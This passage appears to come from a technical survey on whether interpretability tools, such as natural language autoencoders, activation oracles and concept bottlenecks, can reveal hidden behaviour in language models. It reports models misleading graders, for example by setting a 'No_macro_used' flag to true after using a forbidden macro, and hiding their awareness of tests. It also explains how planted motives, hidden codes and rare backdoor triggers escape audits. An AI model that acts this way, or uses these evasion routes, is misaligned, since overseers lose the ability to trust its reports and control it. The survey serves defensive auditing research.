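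Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this objection into a short proof. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, without ever merging two texts. For example, σ could swap every statement of praise with the matching complaint. If the verbalizer applies σ to its descriptions and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

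AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The inverted NLA produces the same reconstructions as the original, so its FVE is the same, but a person would now read that the customer hated the dumplings. No FVE, however high, can therefore show that the words have their ordinary meanings.

The proof does not show that training produces such an NLA. The warm start teaches both halves ordinary English, and the penalty discourages the verbalizer from abandoning it. Denamganaï allows that, among the NLAs that training produces, those with higher FVE might also produce more readable descriptions. But any evidence for this has to come from tests other than reconstruction.

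### Tests for a hidden code

As in Viteri and colleagues' Markovian training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor adapt to each other, so they could develop a private code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by altering the wording of finished descriptions and measuring how far the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French each caused only small losses, which did not grow over training. The losses were large when a model rewrote the descriptions to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims, or compressed them to two or three sentences. These large losses may have increased late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove content as well as change wording.

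Removing contradictions from a description makes the reconstruction worse. If a description gives three incompatible names for a person, a reader learns little from them, but the reconstructor might combine all three into a vector that is closer to the right one than any single name would produce. That would not be a secret code, but the reconstructor would be extracting more information from the text than a person does.

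In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further optimisation would probably lead to hidden encoding in the current design too, although they have not seen it in their runs.

Others have tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) confirmed that the reconstructions for Qwen2.5-7B survive paraphrasing. They collapse when the content words are hidden, as they should if the reconstructor relies on what the text is about.

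Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two NLAs, so that each received descriptions written for the other. The task was to pick the true account of a conversation from several false ones. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with the Qwen descriptions as Qwen's own, which suggests that the Qwen pair has no useful private code. With the Gemma descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, so the Gemma pair may share conventions that Qwen's reconstructor misses. However, this advantage reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, and the reversal remains unexplained.

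Private codes did appear in a much simpler setting. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling gaps in a template, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded gaps affected the reconstruction, compared with 8% to 23% with an independent reconstructor. True claims kept their effect. One code used a detail that the text had not yet mentioned, so the hidden state could not have contained it.

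These verbalizers had started from correct descriptions, so a correct start is not enough to prevent codes. The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the model under study to keep the relevant facts readable by a simple linear probe. This resembles concept supervision in a bottleneck model and has the same limitation, because someone must choose the facts in advance.

### How many of the claims are true?

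Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, because the text is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For instance, the description for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that is relevant to the subject but not mentioned in the passage.

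Most of the false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether any single claim was true.

Although this last result suggests that training should gradually remove false claims, the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed about the same during training, while the quality of the writing declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose.

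The descriptions became more informative even as a larger share of their claims was false. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They gave another model a description and asked it who had lent the book. As training went on, the correct description helped that model more and more, compared with the description of the other text.

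In an audit of the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Only about 2% of these claims had a detectable effect, though the true figure is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Probes also recovered specific facts from the hidden states about three times less accurately than the general subject, which suggests that many of the specifics were missing from those states.

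The warm-start prompt encourages specific examples from the text, and the verbalizer keeps that style. When the hidden state contains the subject but not the details, the verbalizer still writes details, and inventing them carries almost no penalty. This is an inference from the two sets of results, but it fits the Opus 4.6 results, where claims about themes were the most accurate.

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the training signal. The usual loss rewards a description only for moving the best single guess closer to the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state points north, south, east or west with equal probability. Without a description, the best guess is the average of all four, which is zero. A description that means "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is also zero, so the best possible score doesn't improve.

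Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the hidden state along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. A description that narrows the answer to east or west now helps, because the noisy vector is usually closer to one of the two. The share of false or unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, a Swiss open model. The descriptions were about as useful as before. Most of their claims were still not supported by the text, and the new loss, like the old one, does not directly reward truth.

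### Steering with edited descriptions

The accuracy figures are about the input text, but people inspecting a model mostly want to know what it is computing. To test whether the descriptions capture this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them and checked whether the model's behavior changed to match.

In the first experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference

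Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

and added a multiple of Δ to the hidden state at that point. With a large enough multiple, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the hidden state outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for a different layer.

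In the second experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference raised the share of odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. Because the edit did not mention which number to choose, they take the result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. They warn that the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

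Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation. The difference vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that the altered state influences the answer, but the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief.

The experiments also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. If the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a vector that promotes mice, the steering could succeed even when the original description was wrong about the rabbit. The description in the rhyming experiment contained invented material, including a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. A useful control would make the same edit in a sentence the verbalizer had not written. If this steered the model equally well, the original edit's success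 would be little evidence that the description was accurate.

### An NLA that started from false descriptions

A robustness study on Qwen2.5-7B, cited by both Denamganaï and Lek and colleagues, tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's released code and changed only the summaries. In the main experiment, they asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage. After the usual reinforcement learning, another Claude model judged how many of the NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

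| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

The NLA that started from false summaries rebuilt the hidden states almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the first NLA's descriptions very slightly more truthful and the normal NLA's considerably less truthful. The two NLAs show that Denamganaï's conclusion applies in practice, even though they are not exact relabellings of each other.

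Reinforcement learning corrected some faults in the summaries. In another experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every hidden state, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that differ from one passage to the next are harder to remove because they can help the reconstructor.

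The researchers suggest two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true words are enough to produce a high score. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when asked to make everything else false, and the final part of a description contributes most to the reconstruction. An NLA trained on only that part reached an FVE of 0.67, which is strong evidence that most of the score can come from a small part of the text. This explanation would make the result less alarming, because the reconstructor would be using the true part.

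The other explanation is that the false claims vary systematically with the input, so the reconstructor learns what each kind of false claim indicates. If the NLA always described texts about dogs as recipes for bread, the reconstructor could learn to treat a bread recipe as a sign that the text was about dogs. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning.

NLAs with a normal warm start provide some support for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a false claim related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Lek and colleagues describe a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The released Qwen NLA correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are false, but the surnames resemble Grizzell.

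Both explanations are probably partly right. The first has more direct evidence, because training on the final part alone recovered nearly all of the FVE. A further test would be to give the false descriptions to the normal NLA's reconstructor. That reconstructor could use a correctly quoted ending, but it would not have learned what the false claims indicate. If its reconstructions were nearly as good, most of the FVE would come from the true words.

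The study is limited by its use of one small, older model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used. Even its normal NLA was far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6, despite a higher FVE (0.70 against 0.61). A larger model might move further from a false starting point, or it might be better at making false claims informative. The experiment also starts from deliberately false summaries, which no developer would use. It shows that an NLA can have a high FVE when its text is almost entirely false, but it doesn't measure how much of a carefully trained NLA's text is false.

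### NLAs for larger models

The results for the three Claude models give little evidence about the effect of scale. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 had similar FVE curves, and Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout. Yet the Opus 4.6 descriptions scored best on four of five tests of how much useful information they contained. Scores improved over training for every model, although some gains were small. On classification questions about the text, the Opus 4.6 score rose only from 83% to 86%.

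Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their comparison of the models is not controlled, because they chose each model's training budget and settings separately, according to what was practical. Opus 4.6's lower FVE could mean that its hidden states are harder to put into words, or that its NLA needed more training. The better test results could come from the NLA or from Opus 4.6 itself, since a stronger model's hidden states may contain more of the answers.

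Lek and colleagues applied the same tests to four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models, which allows a somewhat better comparison. The table shows how many claims were false or unsupported and how much of the text they took up.

| Model | False or unsupported claims (%) | Share of the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 55.4 |
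| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The larger of the two Gemma models has fewer false claims than the smaller one. Llama-3.3-70B is more than twice the size of the larger Gemma model but shows no further improvement. The training matters about as much as the model. When Lek and colleagues trained a new NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with the standard method, 83.7% of its claims were false, almost nine percentage points lower than in the released version. That difference is as large as the one between the released Qwen and Gemma-3-12B NLAs.

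These figures measure how true the descriptions are, not how much information is hidden in their wording. A larger verbalizer might make fewer mistakes about the text but also have more ways to pass information through its wording. Testing this would require training NLAs of several sizes on the same data, with the same penalty, until they reached the same FVE, and then comparing how much FVE each lost when its descriptions were reworded.

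### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about hidden states instead of describing them freely. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. The researchers give it a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and add the hidden states to the vectors at the placeholders.

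The training data includes about a million questions with known answers. Some are about a system prompt the oracle cannot see, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words just before or after the point where the hidden state was taken. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for three open-weight models and for Claude Haiku 3.5, then tested some of these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On three of four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method.

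An oracle has no reconstructor, so it can't develop a private code with one during training. It is also trained on answers known to be correct, whereas an NLA's descriptions are never checked against the truth. But such answers exist only for some questions, and the inspector has to know what to ask.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle could answer "yes" based on the question alone. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard an unprompted mention in an NLA description as stronger evidence. When they turned their Opus 4.6 verbalizer into an oracle, simply rewording a question shifted its scores by up to 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

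### Decoders that read a list of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a concept bottleneck between the hidden states and the answers. For each token, an encoder compares the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 strongest. A decoder, another copy of the model, receives these 16 concepts and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit the answer.

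Both parts first learn to predict the words that follow in ordinary web text, and the decoder then learns to answer questions. An automated system names the concepts afterwards. A person who doubts an answer can look up which concepts were active, which they can't do with an oracle that reads the whole hidden state. On questions about what the model assumed about a user, the decoder eventually performed as well as a similar decoder without the bottleneck, but the bottleneck lowered performance on some harder tasks.

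Information can still leak in the familiar ways. The encoder passes on each concept's identity and strength, so the decoder receives soft scores. Even without the strengths, choosing 16 of 32,768 concepts can carry about 196 bits per token. The concept names can also be misleading. In one example, the decoder had to determine whether the model assumed that a user asking about hormones was male or female. Two active concepts had names that referred to "Jeff" and "Luis". These concepts could indicate a man without either "Jeff" or "Luis" appearing in the message, so their activity conveyed something that their names state only indirectly.

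### The same test for different tools

Denamganaï compared the text from NLAs and an activation oracle with that of the logit lens, a much simpler tool that lists the tokens a hidden state would favour if it came from the last layer. For each real conversation with a chatbot in the comparison, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two facts. Another language model had to choose the true account after reading only the text a tool produced from one hidden state near the end of the conversation.

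Denamganaï rated each text by how well the judge scored with it, on a scale where 0% is the judge's score with an unrelated text and 100% is a perfect score. The NLA descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 26% for Gemma-3-12B. The oracle for Gemma scored 19%, and the logit lens at most 7%. With the conversation itself, the judge came close to 100%. The oracle might do better in normal use, since Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text." and never asked about the facts in dispute.

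The NLA descriptions were much better at showing which conversation a hidden state came from. This would be expected from Šekrst and Geld's argument, because reconstruction rewards descriptions that identify the source. But some of the missing facts may never have been in the hidden states, because a linear probe that read them directly in Qwen also did poorly, at 17%.

In another test, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. The hint changed some answers, but in other cases the model would have chosen the same option anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to tell them apart. A linear probe trained to distinguish the two cases could do so from the hidden states. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge reading them, or the text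 from either of the other tools, could tell little about whether the hint had changed the answer.

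## What can an auditor conclude from a bottleneck that may leak?

An auditor can read a bottleneck either to find evidence of a hidden behaviour or to rule one out. Finding evidence is easier, because one true sentence among several false ones can give the auditor a lead to check by other means. To rule a behaviour out, the auditor needs scores or text that are complete and true wherever the behaviour could occur, including on untested inputs.

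### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which grades a language model's answers during training. The target had first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

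The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models; listing the habits was not enough. In a typical win, the agent asks for a recipe, notices chocolate in it, and finds NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

Anthropic reports that auditors who had an NLA but no access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In earlier versions of the game, winning had depended on tracing the behaviour to the training data, which may not be possible in a real audit. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

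The NLA was trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA's training brought out this knowledge. That is still a success for an auditor, but it means a description may draw on knowledge in the NLA's own weights as well as on the hidden state it is supposed to describe.

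The choice of layer also helped. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network often named individual habits but did not mention reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that later depth in their general evaluations, so an auditor who did the same would probably have missed the root cause.

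A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden motive, and the audit would detect one 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance only to 8.8%. Ten clean audits would lower it to 2.7% if they were independent, but audits that all read the wrong layer would miss the motive for the same reason.

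### Leads from real audits

NLAs have also produced leads that people could confirm. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the five cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model used it. In one case, "Russian" appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. The team suspected that the cause was training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

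In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The tester rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how internal features influence an output, also found the precomputed answer.

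Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a variable named "No_macro_used" and set it to true. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. Anyone can verify that the variable should have been false, but the model's intention in setting it to true is harder to confirm.

### Signs of unspoken test awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken recognition in Opus 4.6 by taking 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generating a description at each token. They counted a transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to a test in at least one description.

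By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The rate for real conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with 50 real coding transcripts. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little. Under the counting rule, one false alarm per 1,000 descriptions would also be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. The 26% figure is much less vulnerable to either problem.

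Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect such a belief. Adding a vector for test awareness to the hidden states raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. These results support comparisons between evaluations, but a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

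The measure also missed awareness that the model had put in writing. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair that it could use for blackmail. The NLA measure detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it. Sampling explains part of this. If 1% of a transcript's tokens had revealing descriptions, 50 random tokens would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it, so describing more tokens might not have helped.

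Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that translating hidden states into text is proving tractable, but that Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Monitoring that reads hidden states is becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

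### A hidden condition needs one bit

Suppose a coding assistant writes secure code unless the project belongs to a particular company. The part of the model after the bottleneck needs only one bit of information to behave this way, namely whether the project belongs to that company. The table compares this one bit with the maximum number of bits that different bottlenecks can carry.

| Bottleneck | Capacity (bits) | Share taken by one bit (%) |
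|---|---|---|
| 476 hard concept scores | 476 | 0.2 |
| 476 soft scores with 8 usable bits each | 3,808 | 0.03 |
| 500 tokens of text, with one free choice between two wordings per ten tokens | 50 | 2 |

The figures for scores include the bits that state the concepts. In a hard score that is always correct, those bits use the full capacity. The 50-bit figure for text counts only the choice of wording.

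A remedy can remove most of the spare capacity and still leave enough to leak information. Cutting 3,808 bits by 97% would leave about 114 bits. A writer could also repeat the same bit in all 50 wording choices. If a paraphraser replaced nine out of ten of those choices at random, a receiver could still recover the bit by majority vote about 76% of the time.

### What averages hide

Most measures of leakage and concept use are averages over ordinary text. Steerling-8B, for example, has an average concept contribution of 0.876, which is the share of a token's score that comes from its named and unlabelled concepts. Suppose one output in 100,000 bypasses the concepts entirely, so that its concept contribution is zero. The average becomes

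0.876 × (1 − 1/100,000) ≈ 0.87599

This is a fall of less than 0.00001, and the figure still rounds to 0.876.

Estimates of leaked information have the same weakness. If a trigger appears in one input in 100,000, the uncertainty about whether it is present is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.00018 bits, with p = 1/100,000

Even if the concept scores always reveal the trigger, they add no more than this amount to the average leakage. An auditor who measures an average of 0.001 bits and considers it negligible could be missing five such triggers.

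Reading outputs at random is not much better. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 1% chance of including the behaviour, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000. Yet a behaviour that is rare overall could still happen every time under the right condition, such as when the coding assistant writes code for that one company.

### A concept encoder that misreports

Removing all leakage would not solve the problem, because the concept encoder is a learned network and can output a wrong concept. For example, the encoder in the restaurant classifier, with hard scores and no side channel, might have learned to score service as good whenever a review contains the phrase "as luck would have it". If a customer uses that phrase in a complaint about cold food and rude waiters in a quiet room, the encoder will still score the service as good.

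| | Weight | True value | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Good service | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total after subtracting 3 | | −2 | 1 |
| Label | | Unfavourable | Favourable |

An inspector who reads only the scores finds a sensible explanation, in which good service and a quiet room outweigh poor food. The label predictor has applied its weights to the scores correctly. If the phrase is unrelated to the true rating y, the leakage formula I(y; ĉ | c) gives zero, because the false score adds no information about y. Concept accuracy doesn't help either, since it falls by at most 0.001 percentage points if the phrase occurs once in 100,000 reviews.

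An encoder might learn such a rule from an accidental pattern in its concept labels, or someone might plant it by altering those labels. The writer in a text bottleneck can likewise state falsely, in plain English, that the service was good. The wording contains no hidden code, so the falsehood survives paraphrasing and would mislead an unrelated reader too.

An auditor would expose the error by comparing the scores with the review, because concepts such as good service describe the input. This check does not work for a concept such as "believes this is a test", because the auditor has no independent record of what the model believes.

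### Do people notice wrong concepts?

Even when people can check the concepts against the input, they often leave mistakes uncorrected. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model used six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

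| Correct decisions (%) | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76 | 73 |
| Model's label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

People who could see the concepts did only slightly better than the model alone, which would have been right 80% of the time. The overall differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant on either task. Concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes about emails. When the model mislabeled an email, participants who could see the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

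When participants could edit the concepts, they changed 22% of the wrong ones in the emails and 33% in the bird photographs, as well as 9% and 5% of the correct ones. Some people may have noticed an error without editing it, and about a third never edited anything. Among those who did edit, accuracy on the birds was 86%, which was higher than with the label alone, but barely significantly so (p = 0.049). People who chose to edit may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because leaving out the non-editors made no comparable difference for the emails.

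They conclude that concepts are most useful when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. Auditing a frontier model is difficult, but "intends to mislead the grader" is much harder to identify than a striped chest. The participants also saw one mistaken prediction in every five items, and people would probably be less alert to a mistake that occurred once in 100,000.

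### When inspection would be enough

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets out five conditions for what Guide Labs call inherent interpretability:

- Nativeness: the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the contributions assigned to the concepts predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone edits a concept.
- Validity: these edits stay within the range of changes that training prepared the model for.
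- Interpretation: each concept's description accurately states what the concept encodes.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the model reports the remainder.

Guide Labs offer this as a guarantee for particular questions about an output, not a claim that people can understand the whole model. To rule out a behaviour, an auditor needs stronger versions of the last two conditions. The concepts must account for everything that could produce the behaviour, because even a small remainder can carry one bit. The descriptions must also be true on every input where the behaviour could occur. A test on ordinary text shows only that they are usually true.

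The auditor must then work out what the concepts allow the model to do. With ten hard concepts, a computer can list the label for all 1,024 combinations. With 476 concepts the list would be impossibly long, but the weights of a linear label predictor still show what each concept contributes. An auditor can therefore examine everything after a strict bottleneck in a classifier. The encoder is harder to examine because it has to handle an unlimited variety of texts.

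The next table compares the main designs with these requirements. "Not shown" means that no published result described so far establishes the point.

| Design | Does everything reach the output through the concepts or text? | Do they carry only what they say? | Are they true on rare inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with hard scores | Yes | Yes, apart from the encoder's mistakes | Not shown |
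| Classifier with soft scores and automatic concept correction | Yes | Probably not | Not shown |
| Llama3-8B with concept neurons and unlabelled neurons | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| Steerling-8B | No, if only the named concepts count | Not shown | Not shown |
| Image classifier that reads captions | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Natural language autoencoder | No, the model does not use the text | Mostly, according to rewording tests | No, many claims are false even on ordinary text |

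No design meets all three requirements. Classifiers with hard scores come closest, but they only choose among a few labels. The systems that write text, which are more like frontier models, fail the first requirement.

### Six checks and what they leave open

Although inspection alone cannot rule out a hidden behaviour, an auditor can narrow down where one might be. It makes sense to begin with checks that close off a channel, because later results then have fewer possible explanations. At each step, the auditor should list the individual outputs that change, since a single change in 100,000 outputs would barely affect average accuracy.

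1. Threshold the scores. The auditor rounds every concept score to 0 or 1 and reads the inputs for which the label changes. A behaviour that depends on the decimals should be among them, while one that depends on the encoder's mistakes will survive. Rounding protects users only if the developer also releases the rounded version. An auditor who rounds the scores for a test and then approves the original has tested a different model.

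2. Remove the side channel. The auditor replaces the unlabelled neurons or the residual with their averages. If 99% of the predictions stay the same, then 100,000 inputs yield 1,000 changed predictions, which a small team could read. In a text generator with few concepts, nearly every output would change, so the list would not single out anything suspicious. Information mixed into the named scores also remains.

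3. Paraphrase the text. This disrupts codes in the wording, but the choice of facts and any false statements remain, and a signal that the writer repeats often enough may survive as well. When an output changes, the auditor still has to check that the paraphraser did not alter the meaning.

4. Change the reader. If an unrelated model draws the same conclusion from the text, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on a private code, but a false statement in plain language will mislead both models.

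5. Intervene. The auditor sets a concept to its true value, or corrects a sentence, and compares the new output with the one that the concept's weight predicts. An output that stays the same when it should change must depend on something else. Removing the most influential concepts, as in *Gated Concept Adapters*, can show that the output depends on them, but not that it depends on nothing else. Tests on ordinary inputs also miss a route that the model uses only when a trigger is present.

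6. Search rare inputs. None of the other checks can reveal a behaviour unless its trigger appears in the test data, so the auditor has to look for unusual inputs. This is the most expensive check, and it has no natural end.

Random search needs a very accurate way to recognise errors. In 300,000 reviews, an encoder that misreports once in 100,000 would make about three mistakes. If an independent model labelled the same concept with 99% accuracy, its own errors would make it disagree with the encoder on roughly 3,000 other reviews, and the auditor would have to distinguish the encoder's three mistakes from these.

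A targeted search is more efficient than random sampling when the auditor suspects a particular kind of trigger. For the coding assistant, the auditor could submit the same task under thousands of company names and compare the security of the code. This would find the trigger if it is one of those names, but neither this search nor random sampling is likely to find a trigger that is a 20-character password.

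NLAs are too slow for a search of this size. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing 50 hidden states in each of 300,000 outputs would require 7.5 billion tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also warn that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when methods that work directly on the hidden states can detect it. An auditor could run linear probes, which need little compute, on all the outputs and use the NLA only where a probe flags something, but a probe detects only what it was trained to detect.
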